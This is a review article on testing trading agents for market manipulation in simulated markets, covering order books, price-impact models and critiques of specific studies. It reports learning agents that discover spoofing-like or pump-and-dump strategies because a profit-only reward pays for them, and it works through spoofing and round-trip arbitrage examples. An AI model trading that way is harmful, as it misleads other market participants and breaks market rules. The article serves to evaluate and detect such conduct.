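# Realism of simulated markets used to test trading agents for manipulation

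## What a simulated market contains and what a finding of manipulation claims

A trading agent is a program that decides when to buy and sell an asset. Some trading agents follow rules written in full by a programmer. Others learn their rules through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and gradually favors actions that earned more. The newest use a large language model that reads a description of the market and replies with an order. Loosely, market manipulation means artificially moving a price to gain from it, and many countries prohibit it. Rewarding an agent for profit alone does not discourage manipulation, because a dollar made by misleading other traders counts as much as a dollar made by forecasting well.

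Researchers can hardly test on a real exchange whether an agent will learn to manipulate the market, so they use a simulated market, which they also have to design. They decide how far a purchase moves the price, who the other traders are and what information they use, how strongly supply and demand react to price, and what the asset is worth at each moment. Each of these decisions can create or remove an opportunity for manipulation.

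### The order book

Most exchanges let traders submit orders at any time and match them whenever a buyer's price meets a seller's. A limit order states a quantity and the worst price the trader will accept. Orders that find no counterpart wait in the limit order book, the exchange's list of unexecuted buy and sell orders, sorted by price and, within a price, by time of arrival. A small one might look like this:

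| Price | Shares wanted | Shares for sale |
|---|---|---|
| 10.04 | | 300 |
| 10.03 | | 200 |
| 10.02 | | 100 |
| 10.00 | 100 | |
| 9.99 | 200 | |
| 9.98 | 300 | |

The best bid is the highest price any buyer offers, and the best ask is the lowest price any seller accepts. Many simulators use the midpoint between them as the market price, so a best bid of 10.00 and a best ask of 10.02 give a market price of 10.01.

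Now a trader wants to buy 250 shares at once. She takes the 100 at 10.02 and 150 of the 200 at 10.03, and pays 10.026 a share on average. The best ask is now 10.03 and the midpoint 10.015. The half-cent rise in the midpoint is her price impact, the change in price caused by an order or a trade. So far, the midpoint has risen only because she used up the cheapest offers. Whether the rise lasts depends on how other traders respond. Sellers may refill the book at 10.02 within seconds, or other traders may take her purchase as a sign of good news and raise their own bids.

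### The other traders and what they think the asset is worth

In a simulator, the market around the agent under test is made up of simulated traders called background traders. *Spoofing the Limit Order Book* (Wang, Hoang and colleagues, 2021) describes a typical population. Each background trader arrives at random times, withdraws its previous order if that order has not traded, and submits a new limit order for one unit, which is equally likely to be a buy or a sell.

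The price it picks starts from the fundamental value, the underlying worth of the asset that the simulator generates and on which some traders base their orders. In the model of Wang and colleagues this value follows

$$r_t = \max\{0,\ \kappa \bar r + (1-\kappa)\, r_{t-1} + u_t\},$$

where $\bar r$ is a long-run mean, $u_t$ is a random shock and $\kappa$ is the fraction of the gap to the mean that closes at each step. If the mean is 10.00, the last value was 10.20 and $\kappa$ is 0.05, the next value will be 10.19 on average. With $\kappa$ at zero the value wanders without any pull back to the mean. With $\kappa$ at one it has no memory at all. No trader sees $r_t$ directly. Each one sees it with some noise on arrival and works out an estimate of where it will stand when the simulation ends, since that is when the market values all holdings.

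If traders cared only about fundamental value, they would have little reason to trade except their errors in estimating it. Each background trader therefore also has private values, the extra amounts it places on owning each additional unit. These shrink as its holdings grow, as they would for an investor approaching a target position. A trader who buys at 10.02, with a private value of 0.05 for that unit, in a market that ends with a fundamental value of 10.10, gains 10.10 − 10.02 + 0.05 = 0.13, which economists call surplus. The total surplus of all the background traders measures how much they benefit from the market, so the amount by which a manipulator reduces it measures the harm done to them.

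Two kinds of background trader are common in this literature. A zero-intelligence trader submits random orders around its private valuation and ignores the order book, so a misleading order can't fool it. A heuristic belief learning trader can be fooled, because it uses the order book and past trades to estimate which prices others will accept, then picks the order with the highest expected profit.

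The agent under test is another participant, but the experimenter specifies in more detail what it observes, which actions it may take, and what it is rewarded for.

### Three ways to manipulate

Suppose the book is the one in the table and the agent owns 100 shares, which it bought at 10.02. It places an order to buy 2,000 shares at 9.99. That order is behind the orders for 100 shares at 10.00 and the 200 already waiting at 9.99, so it will probably not trade soon. But the book now shows orders to buy 2,600 shares and to sell 600. Traders who take this for demand buy the 600 shares and bid 10.05 for more. The agent sells its 100 shares at 10.05, making 3 cents a share, and cancels the 2,000-share order. That order did not reflect real demand, and the traders who bought because of it will probably have to sell for less.

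This is spoofing, or placing orders one does not intend to trade in order to mislead those who read the order book. The agent risks having its orders filled. If someone sells 500 shares at market before the agent cancels, 100 go to the bid at 10.00, 200 go to the older orders at 9.99, and the agent has to buy the last 200.

In a pump-and-dump, the trades are real. The manipulator buys enough to push the price up, often counting on the rise to draw in other buyers, and then sells at the higher price. Under some rules for how prices respond to orders, this can be profitable even if the rise draws in no other buyers. Such rules permit a dynamic arbitrage, a sequence of trades that starts and ends with no holdings and has a positive expected profit purely through its own price impact.

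Benchmark manipulation is trading to move a published reference price that determines another contract's payout. A trader whose contract pays 50,000 times a share's closing price gains 500 for each cent added to the close, so losing 200 in the share market to raise it by a cent still leaves a profit of 300. Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman note in *An Agent-Based Model of Financial Benchmark Manipulation* that the data behind such benchmarks often come from parties who have reasons to manipulate them.

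### How to measure manipulation

An experimenter with a simulator can run the same trading day twice, which no regulator can do. A paired run is two simulations with the same random draws that differ in one chosen feature. If one run leaves out an agent's suspect orders and the arrivals, shocks and private values stay identical, the difference in the agent's profit is what those orders earned. If the agent makes 300 with the spoof orders and 120 without them, spoofing earned it 180. In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2022) prepared for a similar comparison by giving his hand-written spoofer an "honest" mode that leaves out the manipulative part.

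Removing the manipulative part of a strategy works well when the strategy is scripted, because its author knows which part that is. A strategy that an agent learned has no separate manipulative part. In a pump-and-dump, for example, the same purchases push up the price and build the position, so removing the price manipulation also removes the position.

An alternative is to compare what the agent does and earns with what it would do and earn in a market that does not respond to its trades. Mizuta (2020), in *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?*, did this with a genetic algorithm, a search method that keeps the most successful candidates, recombines them and adds random changes. Each candidate was a list of 800 decisions to buy one share, sell one share or do nothing, and its score was its profit in a simulated market of 900 background traders.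 When trades moved prices, the best list bought heavily early on, waited while trend-following background traders pushed the price higher, and then sold to them. Mizuta then fixed the price path so that the agent's trades could not affect it, and the search found a simple strategy of buying because the price was below fundamental value. The random draws for the background traders were the same in both cases, so the strategies differed because prices responded to the agent's trades in only one of them.

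Much testing takes place in markets that cannot respond to the agent, such as market replay, which uses recorded orders. Manipulation cannot work there, so an agent that appears innocent may have had no opportunity to manipulate. *A Review of Reinforcement Learning in Financial Applications* (2024) notes that many studies of optimal execution, the problem of trading a large order at low cost, overlook market impact when they train or test on historical data.

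The comparison is biased against detecting manipulation, though, because price impact is a cost even for an honest trader, whose purchases push up the price she pays. An agent may manipulate the responsive market and still earn less there than in the unresponsive one, if the ordinary costs of impact exceed its gains from manipulation. Higher profit in the responsive market is therefore a strong hint of manipulation, but lower profit does not rule it out.

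Instead of profit, one can measure how far the price is from fundamental value, for instance as the average absolute gap over the run. This is possible only in a simulator, because nobody knows the fundamental value in a real market. This measure also means little without a paired run that omits the suspect conduct, because prices stray from fundamental value even in honest markets. Every trader works from noisy estimates, and a large honest order will push prices further away for a while. The two runs should therefore be compared to see how much the gap grows when the suspect conduct is present, and whether it grows in the direction that profits the agent.

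Profit alone is weak evidence of manipulation. The agent in Mizuta's unresponsive market made money by buying at a low price, which markets are supposed to reward. A manipulator can also earn less in the market where it trades. In *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark*, Shearer and Rauterberg (2022) found that their manipulator's gains in the market itself fell while its gains on the benchmark rose by more, so its trading profit alone would not have revealed the manipulation.

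Cancelled orders alone are no better as a sign of manipulation. Every background trader in the model of Wang and colleagues cancels its unfilled order each time it returns to the market, because its information has changed, so a test based on the number of cancellations would wrongly flag them all. Most of the information is in the sequence of events. In Byrd's example, a trader buys shares, places three more buy orders below the best bid, sells the shares, and then cancels the three orders, which looks like spoofing. If the same eight actions are rearranged so that the sale comes before most of the buy orders and the purchase comes near the end, the trading no longer looks suspicious, although there are still three cancellations.

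### Intent

United States commodities law, as Byrd quotes it, defines spoofing as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution", and no measurement of profits or prices can establish that intent. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which enforces the law, has said in its guidance that reckless trading is not a spoofing violation. Byrd cautiously suggests that a learning agent may currently break no rule when it spoofs if its builder never meant it to. Mizuta reports a similar argument by Scopino in the *Florida Law Review* that if an automated trader manipulates at its own discretion, the human who built it may escape liability, leaving nobody liable.

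It is unclear what intent would mean for a table of numbers that maps market states to actions. In a simulator, researchers can instead test what an order was useful for by retraining the agent in a market where other traders cannot see waiting orders. If the agent stops placing large orders away from the best price, those orders were useful because other traders could see them. If it keeps placing them, they served some other purpose, perhaps buying cheaply when the price dips. A court might or might not accept an order's function as a stand-in for a state of mind, but the experiment gives "manipulation" a testable meaning in a simulation, as long as nobody takes the word to mean "illegal".

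Trading can closely resemble illegal manipulation without being treated as illegal. Pinging is the practice of placing orders between the best bid and best ask and cancelling them almost instantly, to find out whether a large hidden order is there. One research group modelled pinging and spoofing side by side as variants of a single idea, while noting that regulators treat only spoofing as illegal.

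### Choosing a manipulative action and discovering one

In *Learning Unfair Trading*, Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard (2015) asked whether spoofing could be the best strategy for a trader who wants a portfolio of two futures contracts to grow quickly in a rising market. Their work is now mainly of historical interest, but it clearly shows how much an experimenter can settle in advance. The model is a small grid, with no order book or background traders. Each cell stands for a level of portfolio growth, and the trader moves between cells by buying or selling. An obstacle in one cell represents poor liquidity, a lack of people to trade with. The trader has four honest moves, a manipulative version of each, and the option of doing nothing. A manipulative move against the obstacle shifts it to a different cell and opens the way.

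When honest and manipulative moves cost the same, manipulative moves were among the optimal choices in most cells. From one cell, the manipulator reached the goal in two steps, while the honest trader needed four. Raising the cost of every manipulative move from 1 to 4.53, to represent a fine, left only honest moves optimal. Making manipulation unreliable was a weaker deterrent. Some manipulative moves stayed optimal even when the obstacle shifted only one time in ten.

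The authors wrote the manipulative moves and their effect on liquidity into the grid, so the agent only had to choose among moves and did not discover manipulation. It did not learn by trial and error either, because the authors solved the spoofing model with value iteration, which calculates the best policy from rules already known. They acknowledge that manipulation might not be optimal in other grids, which would have removed the subject of the paper. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026) makes the same criticism, that the model assumed the mechanism and so the agent had none to learn. Such a model can show how large a fine must be to deter spoofing by making it unprofitable, if spoofing works as the model assumes.

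Mizuta's agent is at the other end of the range. It could buy, sell or wait, and no action carried a label or a built-in manipulative effect. Agents that may also place and cancel orders fall somewhere between, since they have the actions needed for a spoof but still have to combine them. Some designs are mixed. *Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets* (Zhou, Chen and Wei, 2026) lets a large institution trade with itself, which traders call wash trading, and includes a rule that doing so pushes the price up. The institution used the rule, as expected, but it also kept running its cycles of buying, pushing and selling when the rule was switched off after training. Its average return was 39.7% with the rule off, compared with 36.7% with it on.

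### Four claims and the evidence for each

Someone who reports manipulation in a simulated market may be claiming that a learning agent can discover manipulation where it is profitable, that a mechanism works under stated conditions, that the gain has a given size in a real market, or that such conduct is common. People easily move from one claim to the next, but each needs very different evidence.

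A single clean case is enough to show that an agent can find manipulation. Mizuta ran his search once, on one set of background traders, and reasonably argues that one success proves a possibility. The winning list of 800 trades fits only that market and would be useless in another, so it doesn't show how easily or how often an agent would find manipulation. A clean case needs ordinary actions, a reward equal to the money earned, and an independent check that manipulation is profitable in that market. Without the check, an agent's failure to find manipulation can't be interpreted. Tsaknaki and colleagues made this check by first computing profitable round trips with full knowledge of how prices respond. They then trained an agent that lacked this knowledge, for 500 episodes. At low and intermediate volatility, the agent's average profit over 1,000 test runs was small but distinguishable from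 zero. At high volatility, noise hid the opportunity that still existed, and neither the agent's profit nor that of the strategies computed with full knowledge could be distinguished from zero.

However, the paper's reward falls short of the standard. A purchase reduces cash by price times quantity, but the paper's reward formula adds that amount, so buying raises the agent's reward at each step whether or not the agent plans to sell later. In the paper's own test with the sign reversed, the agent sold first instead. The reward already favoured the direction in which the agent traded, so "discovered" is a bit strong.

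A mechanism claim is a claim that a strategy works under certain conditions and does not work without them. Testing it requires a comparison in which the experimenter changes only the condition. Zhou and colleagues make such a comparison for the rule that price moves with the square root of net demand. In a simplified set of equations for their market, replacing the square root with a straight proportion eliminated the self-sustaining cycles. A mechanism claim needs to specify which outcome it covers, because the conditions for a lasting cycle differ from the conditions for profiting by moving prices. The institution in their market still found profitable strategies when it had slightly too little capital to sustain cycles.

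Claims about the size of an effect in a real market require much more: measured responses of real traders to such orders, fees, the losses when a spoof order trades by accident, the risk of penalties, and a range that reflects the uncertainty in all of these. Simulated returns can be mistaken for such estimates. Martínez-Miranda and colleagues reported average profits of 7.68% for spoofing, 6.85% for honest trading and 5.83% for buying and holding over 92-day periods of two American stock indexes. But recorded index prices cannot respond to simulated orders, so the spoofer's advantage must have come from the study's assumptions about spoofing. Its lead of 0.83 percentage points over honest trading is also small compared with a standard deviation of nearly 6 points. Tsaknaki and colleagues used market data for Microsoft shares to set the highest of their three volatility levels, the one at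 which the profit was indistinguishable from noise.

No simulation can establish by itself that manipulation is common. An experimenter can train an agent a hundred times and count the runs that end in manipulation, but the count describes only one simulated market and one training method. Prevalence in real markets depends on which agents firms deploy, how they train them, and what their compliance departments stop. A claim about simulations can become a broader claim within a single paper. In *The Agentic Regulator*, a proposal for governing AI in finance, Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025) write that agents in market simulations can learn manipulative strategies, and later that agentic AI "even leads to" market manipulation in financial uses. A reader could easily take the later wording for a report on real markets.

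Measuring how common manipulation is requires records that identify who placed each order, but public market data are anonymous. Wang and colleagues cite one of the few studies with such records, in which Lee, Eom and Park used complete order and trade data from the Korea Exchange that identified individual accounts. They found that some investors placed orders with little chance of trading to create an imbalance in the order book, mostly in volatile shares of smaller companies.

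## Choosing the simulator and how its prices respond to orders

An agent that buys 250 shares uses up offers in the order book, and other traders may change their orders in response. Cheridito and Weiss (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market and Limit Orders*, call the first effect direct impact and the second indirect impact. Spoofing depends entirely on indirect impact, since the spoofer hopes the order never trades. A pump-and-dump can work through either. A simulator that lacks either effect therefore rules out some kinds of manipulation.

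### Four kinds of simulator

Market replay presents the agent with recorded orders in their original sequence. The simplest version fills the agent's orders at the recorded price, so they have no impact. A more careful version rebuilds the order book and lets the agent trade in it, so that a purchase removes offers. As Cheridito and Weiss point out, recorded data can supply direct impact in this way but never indirect impact, because the recorded traders cannot react to the agent. A spoof order for 2,000 shares, for example, changes nobody's behaviour in a replay. A replay with a rebuilt book can still show one part of benchmark manipulation, because a large purchase will have moved the reference price if the exchange samples it a few seconds later.

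A second design replaces the other traders with a price-impact formula. After each trade, the simulator moves the price by an amount that depends on the size of the trade, and usually adds random noise. This is fast, and a researcher can often calculate the most profitable strategy exactly and compare a learning agent with it. But the formula usually takes only trades as input. Waiting orders then don't affect the price, so spoofing can't arise, and whether a pump-and-dump is profitable depends on the shape of the price-impact curve the researcher chose.

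In an interactive simulation, the other traders are programs that submit orders. In ABIDES, an open-source simulator, traders and a simulated exchange send each other messages with adjustable delays, timed to the nanosecond. PyMarketSim is an environment for training agents by reinforcement learning among background traders much like those of Wang and colleagues. JaxMARL-HFT runs many learning agents at once on graphics processors and combines them with recorded orders. The learning agents can react to each other, but the recorded orders stay fixed. Interactive simulation can in principle show every kind of manipulation, but in practice it shows only the kinds that the background traders are programmed to respond to, so it can't show spoofing misleading anyone if all of them are zero-intelligence traders.

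Generative models are the newest option. Researchers train them on recorded orders to produce the next order from the recent ones, much as a language model produces the next word. The agent's orders become part of the recent history, so the generated orders can respond to them, even to those that wait in the book without trading. But the model learns these responses from correlations. In real records, heavy buying often coincides with good news, and the price stays up because of the news. A model trained on such records may keep the price up after an agent's uninformed purchases too, which would make a pump-and-dump look more profitable than it is. Very large or oddly repeated orders are also rare in the data, so the model's response to them is close to a guess. If that response happens to be profitable for the agent, training will push the agent towards those orders.

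| Simulator | Response to the agent's trades | Response to its waiting orders |
|---|---|---|
| Replay at recorded prices | None | None |
| Replay with a rebuilt book | Offers disappear until recorded orders replace them | None from other traders |
| Price-impact formula | Whatever the formula specifies | Usually none |
| Interactive simulation | Background traders meet a changed book and hold different positions | Only from traders who read the book |
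| Generative model | Learned from correlations in past orders | Learned from correlations in past orders |

### The same kind of order in a replay and an interactive market

Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues (2019), in *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies*, used ABIDES to compare replay with interactive simulation. For the replay, they used an hour of recorded trading containing 86,615 order events. They had an agent send a single order to buy twice the number of shares on offer at the best price, repeated this at 100 moments, and did the same with sell orders. They then compared the midpoint with that of an undisturbed replay. The price moved abruptly after the order, then back towards its undisturbed path. After sales it reached that path and stayed there, while after purchases it approached the path without settling on it.

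The interactive market had 100 zero-intelligence traders. The agent bought or sold everything available within 1% of the best price, and a paired run left the order out. Across 100 such pairs, the price settled at a new level instead of returning to where it would have been without the order.

In the replay, the recorded orders pull the price back because real traders chose their prices on a day when nobody made the extra purchase. Balch and colleagues offer three explanations for the lasting change in the interactive market. First, the large order thins the book, although this should matter only until each background trader has returned and replaced its old order. Second, the background traders hold different numbers of shares afterwards, so they value further shares differently. Third, some of them accept the current best price when it gives them enough of the surplus they want, so a shift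 in that price changes what they do. None of these effects requires a trader to learn anything from the order, so background traders that infer nothing from the book can still produce a long-lasting price impact.

The two experiments also differ in order size, time scale and the process behind the price, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of interaction. Balch and colleagues think the lasting price change agrees better with existing models of price impact, but they decline to call either method more realistic. The difference could easily decide the result of a pump-and-dump test, because an agent in the replay has to sell while the price is falling back to its recorded path, whereas in the interactive market the increase lasts and the agent can sell from the higher price.

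### Round trips that profit from the price rule alone

Suppose a simulator moves the price permanently by the square root of each order's size, in cents, and fills the order at the new price. Starting from 10.00, a trader buys nine shares one at a time. Each purchase adds a cent, so she pays from 10.01 to 10.09, an average of 10.05. Then she sells all nine in one order. The square root of nine is three, so the price falls three cents to 10.06, and she makes a cent a share. She has misled nobody, and the price is now 6 cents above its starting point, so she can do it again. If each share moved the price by one cent instead, her sale would take it back to 10.00 and she would lose 5 cents a share.

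Her profit is a dynamic arbitrage. It arises because the square root is concave. Doubling an order less than doubles its impact, so many small purchases raise the price more than one large sale lowers it. *Price Manipulation and Quasi-Arbitrage* (Huberman and Stanzl, 2004) proves that if price impact is permanent and does not change over time, it must be linear in order size to prevent a series of trades with unlimited expected profit and negligible risk by comparison. Many models add a temporary impact, an extra cost that affects only the price of the trade itself. This temporary impact may be nonlinear, but the permanent impact must still be linear.

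Real price impact tends to fade, so many simulators let it decay. The usual form is

$$S_t = S_0 + \int_0^t f(v_s)\, G(t-s)\, ds + \text{noise},$$

where $v_s$ is the speed of trading at time $s$, $f$ turns speed into impact, and $G$ is the share of that impact that remains after a given time. Gatheral (2010), in *No-dynamic-arbitrage and market impact*, started from the requirement that a round trip should never have a negative cost on average, and worked out which pairs of $f$ and $G$ satisfy it. Exponential decay, in which the same fraction of the remaining impact disappears in every period, is compatible only with linear impact. *Cross-impact and no-dynamic-arbitrage* (2016) cites a broader result from 2011, that nonlinear impact is inconsistent with any decay function that has a finite value at time zero. A concave $f$ therefore needs a $G$ that starts out infinite and drops steeply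 at once, as an inverse power of time does, and even then only some combinations are safe.

Permanent impact and exponential decay are the easiest choices to program, but both permit free profits if the impact curve is concave. A linear curve removes those profits but is less realistic. *Permanent market impact can be nonlinear* (2013) points out that if each trade has linear impact, the lasting impact of a whole large order is linear too, whereas empirical studies usually find a square-root curve, or at least a concave one.

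A simulator can avoid this problem by making the price depend on the square root of the trader's total net purchases, rather than adding up a square root for every order. Nine shares then raise the price by 3 cents however she splits them, and selling nine brings it back to 10.00, so no round trip makes money. This difference helps explain two results that seem to conflict. Gatheral's model with nonlinear impact and exponential decay permits manipulation, while an order-book model by Alfonsi and Schied, which also has nonlinear impact and exponential recovery, does not. Gatheral, Schied and Slynko, in *Exponential Resilience and Decay of Market Impact*, showed that the results are compatible. They also regard the possibility of manipulation as a reason to reject a price model. On that view, an agent that makes money by manipulating prices in such a model has found a flaw in the simulator,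 which is some evidence of its ability to search but tells us very little about markets.

### A worked round trip

Tsaknaki and colleagues built such an opportunity into their market on purpose. In each of 21 steps, the agent trades a quantity $v_t$, positive for a purchase and negative for a sale, and must end with no holdings. The market price and the price at which the agent trades are

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + \theta\,\mathrm{sign}(v_t)|v_t|^{\delta} + \sigma \xi_t, \qquad \tilde S_t = S_{t-1} + \kappa v_t.$$

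Here $\theta = 0.0001$ sets the permanent impact and $\kappa = 0.0003$ sets the temporary impact. The volatility is $\sigma$, and $\xi_t$ is random noise with a mean of zero. The exponent $\delta$ is 0.1, so a trade a hundred times larger moves the market price only about 1.6 times as far.

Take an agent that buys 0.226 shares a step for 14 steps and then sells twice as fast for 7. It buys and sells 3.164 shares in total. Leaving out the noise, which averages to zero, and measuring all prices from the starting price gives:

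| | Buying | Selling |
|---|---|---|
| Shares per step | 0.226 | 0.452 |
| Change in market price per step | +0.0000862 | −0.0000924 |
| Average market price when trading | 0.000560 | 0.000929 |
| Temporary impact per share | +0.000068 | −0.000136 |
| Average price paid or received | 0.000628 | 0.000794 |

Selling twice as fast moves the price only 7% further per step and takes half as many steps, so the agent sells most of its shares before the price has fallen far. It gains about 0.000166 per share, or 0.00052 in total.

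With linear impact ($\delta = 1$) the opportunity disappears. The expected profit of any trading plan is

$$-\theta \sum_{t<j} v_t v_j - \kappa \sum_t v_t^2 .$$

The trades in a round trip add up to zero, so the square of their sum is also zero, and the first sum equals minus half the sum of squared trades. The expected profit is $(\theta/2 - \kappa)\sum_t v_t^2$. Here $\theta/2 - \kappa$ is −0.00025 and the squared trades in the plan above add up to 2.145, so the same plan has an expected loss of about 0.00054.

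The loss depends on $\kappa$ being larger than $\theta/2$, because in this market a trade executes before its own permanent impact moves the price. Someone who buys one share pays $S_0 + \kappa$, the price then rises by $\theta$, and she sells at $S_0 + \theta - \kappa$. If $\kappa$ is below $\theta/2$, she makes a profit even though the impact is linear. A builder who chooses linear impact to rule out such profits therefore also has to check whether a trade executes before or after the price moves.

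Raising $\kappa$ protects the concave market much less. If the agent buys at speed $\alpha$ and sells at a fixed multiple of that speed, its gain from permanent impact grows as $\alpha^{1.1}$ and its temporary cost as $\alpha^2$. The gain is always larger at a low enough speed, so a higher $\kappa$ makes the profitable plan smaller but doesn't eliminate it. A fixed cost per share would eliminate it, because at low speeds that cost shrinks more slowly than the gain. The model has no fees or bid-ask spread. In the worked plan, a cost of 0.000166 for each share bought and resold would take the whole profit.

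The exponent matters even more. The best plan with one buying speed and one selling speed buys for 18 steps and sells for 3, for an expected profit of 0.00104. With an exponent of 0.5 (a square root), the best such plan earns about 0.00006. The reported profits thus depend on a curve far flatter than the square root discussed in most of this literature.

### Whether a learning agent finds the round trip

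Tsaknaki and colleagues compared five ways of finding a profitable plan. Two used the true parameters. One was the best plan with two trading speeds, and the other was a numerical optimizer that could choose a different trade at every step. The optimizer started from 500 random plans because the problem has many local optima. Two more methods used the same form of equations but estimated the parameters from 500 or 5,000 simulated large orders. The fifth was a reinforcement learning agent that observed only its holdings, the time and the price. It used one neural network to choose trades and another to estimate how much each trade would eventually earn.

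Each cell below gives the average profit over 1,000 test runs, followed in brackets by the p-value, the probability of a result at least this far from zero if the true average were zero. The two methods with estimated parameters were repeated 100 times, and their brackets instead give the share of repetitions with a statistically significant result.

| Method | Low volatility (0.002) | Intermediate (0.003) | High (0.0168) |
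|---|---|---|---|
| Two speeds, true parameters | 0.0013 (0.01) | 0.0014 (0.07) | 0.0032 (0.48) |
| Optimizer, true parameters | 0.0023 (0.02) | 0.0025 (0.11) | 0.0048 (0.58) |
| Estimates from 5,000 orders | 0.0013 (36%) | 0.0001 (5%) | −0.4082 (33%) |
| Estimates from 500 orders | −0.1071 (54%) | −0.2562 (34%) | −0.5942 (46%) |
| Learning agent | 0.0005 (0.001) | 0.0005 (0.01) | 0.0011 (0.40) |

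The learning agent did much better than the method that estimated parameters from an equally small sample. At high volatility, that method's average estimate of the exponent was 0.99, when the true value was 0.1, and trading on wrong parameters lost large sums. At low volatility, the method with 5,000 orders estimated the parameters well and earned more than the agent.

At intermediate volatility, the paper's results show a statistically significant profit only for the agent, although its text also reports one for the two-speed plan and the estimates from 5,000 orders. The two-speed plan has a p-value of 0.07, and the estimates from 5,000 orders are significant in 5% of repetitions, which is what chance alone would produce. The agent's p-value is low partly because it traded cautiously. It earned a fifth of what the optimizer earned, but its profits varied less than a sixth as much from run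 to run.

The expected profit of a fixed plan does not depend on volatility, but high volatility makes that profit harder to detect in test runs. At high volatility, the two-speed plan's profit had an expected value of 0.00104 and a standard deviation of 0.1442, so it would take roughly 77,000 runs for the average to be two standard errors above zero. A trader cannot repeat a day that many times, but a researcher can avoid the noise by putting the plan's trades into the formula for expected profit.

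The shape of the learned strategy is also somewhat suspect. The agent bought for the first 20 steps and sold everything in the last one. At low and intermediate volatility it earned about 0.0005, which is the expected profit of the best plan of that shape. But the experiment required the agent to end with no holdings, and the reward formula, as noted earlier, already favoured buying, so the agent only had to work out how much to buy at each step.

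### Is square-root impact necessary?

Zhou and colleagues make a stronger claim about the impact curve, namely that manipulation cycles require a square root. Their market trades one stock once a day. Of its 20,000 retail traders, 70% are more likely to buy after the price has risen over the past five days, and the rest trade at random. The institution is a small neural network with 530 adjustable parameters. It observes seven quantities, among them its holdings, its profit so far and the distance of the price from fundamental value, and decides how much to buy and sell. An evolutionary search adjusted the network over 800 generations to increase its return over 2,000 trading days. The price changes each day by

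$$\frac{\Delta P}{P} = \lambda\,\mathrm{sign}(D)\sqrt{|D|/V_0},$$

where $D$ is net demand and $V_0$ a base level of daily volume. In addition, the price moves back towards fundamental value by 1% of the gap each day.

Over 20 test runs, the institution returned 37.7% on average and 51% at best, with 8 to 11 cycles per run. In a typical cycle it bought for 26 days, pushed the price up for 38 days while buying and selling at the same time, sold for about 130 days and waited for 28. In the same market, buying and holding lost 33.4%, and rules that followed or opposed recent price changes lost between 0.6% and 3.9%. A simpler network with 162 parameters and no memory averaged 50%, so the strategy doesn't depend on the type of network.

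Switching off the wash-trading rule after training was a frozen-policy test, in which an already trained agent trades unchanged in an altered market. Two more frozen-policy tests also made little difference, with an average return of 37.6% without the daily limit on price changes and 37.1% without a rule that weakens herding while the institution sells. So the trained strategy still works without these rules. Finding out what an agent would have learned in a market that never had them would take a retraining test, in which the agent is trained from scratch in the altered market.

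The 20,000 retail traders have very little effect on the price. At the paper's settings, the institution's demand is about 140 times as large as the demand from herding. In a simplified set of equations, removing retail demand reduces the size of the price cycle only from 2.27% to 2.17%. The market is therefore mostly a price-impact formula with one agent trading against it. The formula combines concave impact with exponential decay, which Gatheral showed permits manipulation, so profitable round trips were predictable before any training.

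The institution bought in 26 days and sold over 130, even though a concave impact curve rewards slow buying and fast selling, as in the worked example. Something besides the asymmetry between small and large orders probably contributes to its profit. None of the frozen-policy tests changed the impact curve, so they can't show what it is.

The paper also did not train or run any agent under linear impact. It replaced square-root impact with linear impact only in the simplified equations, where a smooth rule stands in for the institution, with settings taken from the network trained under square-root impact. The cycles vanished there, but an agent trained from the start under linear impact might trade quite differently from that rule.

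Replacing the square root with a straight line also weakened the price response to small demand, because the authors kept the same coefficient $\lambda$. Demand of a quarter of the base volume moves the price by $\lambda/2$ under the square root but only by $\lambda/4$ under the straight line. They attribute the missing cycles to the linear response near zero demand, which they say is too weak to overcome the forces that steady the market. In their equation for the onset of cycles, the impact curve enters only through its slope at zero demand, so a steep enough straight line would cross the same threshold, at least by that equation.

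The paper also contradicts itself on stability. According to the abstract and discussion, linear impact makes the retail market stable under all conditions, but according to the theory section, it overwhelms the damping and makes the market unstable at moderate levels of herding. If the theory section is right, retail traders might produce cycles under linear impact without any institution, and "necessary" would be wrong for a different reason.

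In the simplified equations, lasting cycles begin when the institution's capital reaches 1.31% of the value of the freely traded shares, but a strategy can profit with less. With only 1%, the search found one with a return of 168%. The main text gives the final return as the only reward, while the supplement mentions a bonus for completing cycles, which would make "spontaneous" cycles much less surprising. But an agent retrained without the bonus still completed 6 to 11 cycles, with a higher realized profit.

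### Concave impact without free profits

Donier, Bonart and colleagues (2015), in *A fully consistent, minimal model for non-linear market impact*, obtained square-root impact in a market where no round trip is profitable on average. They model the latent order book, which contains everyone's intentions to buy and sell, including those not yet sent to an exchange. Trading keeps using up the intentions closest to the current price, so their density is low near that price and rises in proportion to the distance from it. If $\mathcal{L}$ is the slope of that rise, raising the price by $y$ uses up $\mathcal{L}y^2/2$ shares of selling interest, so a quick purchase of $Q$ shares raises the price by $\sqrt{2Q/\mathcal{L}}$, and a purchase four times as large raises it twice as much. During a slow purchase, new intentions fill the gap, and for a fixed trading time the impact of a small order is proportional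 to its size.

A quick purchase uses up the sellers above the price and leaves few buyers just below the new one, so the price falls quickly when the trader starts to sell. Suppose she buys at a steady speed for an hour and then sells at the same speed. If she trades slowly, the price is back at its starting level after a quarter of an hour of selling, when she has sold only a quarter of her shares. If she trades fast, it gets there sooner. Either way, her average sale price is below her average purchase price. Donier and colleagues proved that no schedule of buying and selling back the same number of shares makes a profit, by writing the cost of the round trip as a sum of squares, which can't be negative.

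So a concave impact curve does not by itself create a dynamic arbitrage. In the nine-share example, the effect of the final sale depended only on its size, whereas in the latent order book it also depends on how the trader's recent orders have changed the book. Donier and colleagues cite studies that find square-root impact in stocks, futures, options and Bitcoin between 1995 and 2014, but those studies measure the impact of large orders that traders execute in many pieces. The impact of single orders varies with the design of the market. The evidence therefore doesn't justify applying a square root separately to each day or step and adding up the results, as Zhou and colleagues do.

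*A Generalized Langevin Model of Latent Liquidity and Concave Price Impact* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different mechanism. In its model, the price responds in proportion to net trading, and the concavity comes from other orders that push back against any displacement of the price. Round trips again have a non-negative expected cost. The proof measures costs in logarithms of the price, so costs in ordinary money would need a separate argument. The paper also leaves open whether the model allows transaction-triggered manipulation, in which someone who wants to sell can reduce her costs by buying along the way.

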